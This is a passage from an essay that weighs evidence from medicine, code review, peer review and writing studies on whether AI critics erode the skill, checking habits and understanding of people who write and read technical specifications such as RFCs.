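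The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had kept their skill but got out of the habit of searching carefully.

An editor who uses an AI critic on IETF drafts could end up in the Polish doctors' position when reviewing a confidential ISO draft that can't go into the same tool. The editor might know how to find a missing case but not look hard enough.

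The Norwegian result is only weak evidence that a critic is harmless. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

All 13 doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it provides little evidence about people who learn with AI from the start. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates the use of existing skills from the formation of new ones, and argues that data on AI use mostly capture the first. A working group could publish good specifications for years because its senior editors had learned to find missing cases without AI. The group would find out whether newcomers could do it too only when those editors retired. No one has yet proved that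 AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

Evidence from colonoscopy can't show whether authors understand their own documents, because the doctors search for polyps and don't design anything. It covers skill and the habit of checking in a quick visual task, which may differ from reading a protocol over several weeks.

### Where people look and what they accept

Software developers who start from an AI's criticism of code tend to focus on the places it mentions. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in short programs and asked 29 developers to review the programs. Some reviews started from ChatGPT's comments, some from no comments, and some from a complete list of the planted faults, which the developers believed an AI had produced.

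The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. Those given either list concentrated on the lines it mentioned, while those without a list commented on a wider range of places. ChatGPT's comments increased the number of minor faults developers reported, but not the number of serious ones. Even the complete list saved no time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code.

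The lists didn't make developers more confident in their reviews either. Tufano and colleagues suggest that this may be because an AI review points to possible problems without helping anyone understand the program better.

If that is right, an editor's understanding comes mainly from writing the text, with or without a critic. Suppose an editor writes 100 clauses and an AI critic comments on 12. The editor has thought about all 100, and has thought twice about those 12. If an AI writes the clauses and the editor questions 12, the editor may read the other 88 only quickly. But an editor who writes less carefully because a critic will follow loses some of the advantage.

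Tufano's developers reviewed somebody else's code. Authors know the parts of their own text that a critic hasn't mentioned, so they may be less likely to overlook them. The experiment also ended with the reviews, so it can't show whether the developers would have searched differently when working without AI a month later.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 in which reviewers wrote their reviews before seeing the AI's comments. About 27% of those who received feedback changed their reviews, as did 9.4% of the control group. Reviewers used only 17.7% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 89% in Tufano's experiment. They may have found it easier to disagree with the AI because they had already formed an opinion. But they could also ignore suggestions without any effort, and most of the suggestions were about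 vague wording, not faults.

Two of the reviewers show how differently people can respond to a critic. One had complained that a paper's theorems relied on a strong assumption. When the AI asked why that was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers, explained how they had dealt with the assumption and said what the new paper should add. The other had complained that a method was tested on only one kind of visual task. The AI suggested two questions to ask, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word.

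The first reviewer had to think about the paper again and could probably have defended the new comment. The second may not have thought about the paper any further. The AI gave both of them feedback, but it also supplied the second reviewer's wording, and an AI critic can become an author this way.

Feedback also made discussions slightly longer, and reviewers' replies to authors grew by an average of six words. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Those 100 came from reviewers who had used most of the suggestions they received, so the figure doesn't describe everyone who got feedback. Thakkar and colleagues didn't test how well reviewers understood the papers, or whether they wrote better reviews later without AI.

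### Comparing advice with drafts

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) compares two kinds of AI writing help more directly, in an experiment with 176 people. AI text suggestions lowered writers' sense that the text was their own by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale, and AI coaching lowered it by about 0.85. If editors react the same way, limiting AI to advice may do little to make them feel that a specification is theirs.

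People can feel they own a text without understanding it. When the AI matched its suggestions to the writer's style, people regained about 0.43 points of ownership, but a familiar style doesn't require the writer to think any harder. An editor could feel that an AI-written clause was her own because it sounded like her, and still be unable to explain it.

An AI draft can also prompt people to check their own judgement. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) studied university teaching assistants who received AI-drafted feedback on students' homework. They tended to adapt the drafts instead of copying them, and some said the drafts had revealed errors they had missed. For 3.9% of submissions, they said they would have given a lower grade after seeing the draft. An editor who has already worked out a clause could similarly compare it with an AI's version and investigate any difference.

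In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial with 354 students, 11 teaching assistants commented on essays with or without AI suggestions. Students wrote better revisions when the teaching assistants had AI suggestions. They had to make the changes themselves, as a specification's editor would after reading a critic's report. But the trial had no group whose essays AI rewrote, and a better essay doesn't prove that its writer understands the subject better.

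Although its participants were teenagers learning maths, Bastani's trial bears more directly on the critic role than either of these classroom studies because, unlike them, it tested what people could do later without AI.

### Engineers who only read the document

The argument that writing preserves understanding applies to the few people who write a specification. Most engineers who build products from it did not help write it and have to learn the rules by reading.

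Reviewers may read a draft more closely if they know AI wrote it. In an eye-tracking study of code review, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers spent longer looking at code labelled as AI-written, though many said they reviewed all code the same way. A specification labelled as AI-written might get extra attention too, while one that people wrote and an AI checked might not. But looking at a passage for longer doesn't guarantee that a reader understands it.

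Once a specification is published, engineers may have AI read it for them. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported reading documentation less often when they work with AI. They also reported relying less on learning programming languages and the details of other people's software, though the results don't show what they learn instead.

An engineer who asks an AI to build a product from RFC 7728 may never read the section on the PAUSED message. The AI would have to choose a number for the early pause, and the engineer might never notice the gap that Nicholas Wilson reported. If fewer engineers read RFCs closely, fewer gaps like this will reach the errata system, even in documents that people wrote and fully understood.
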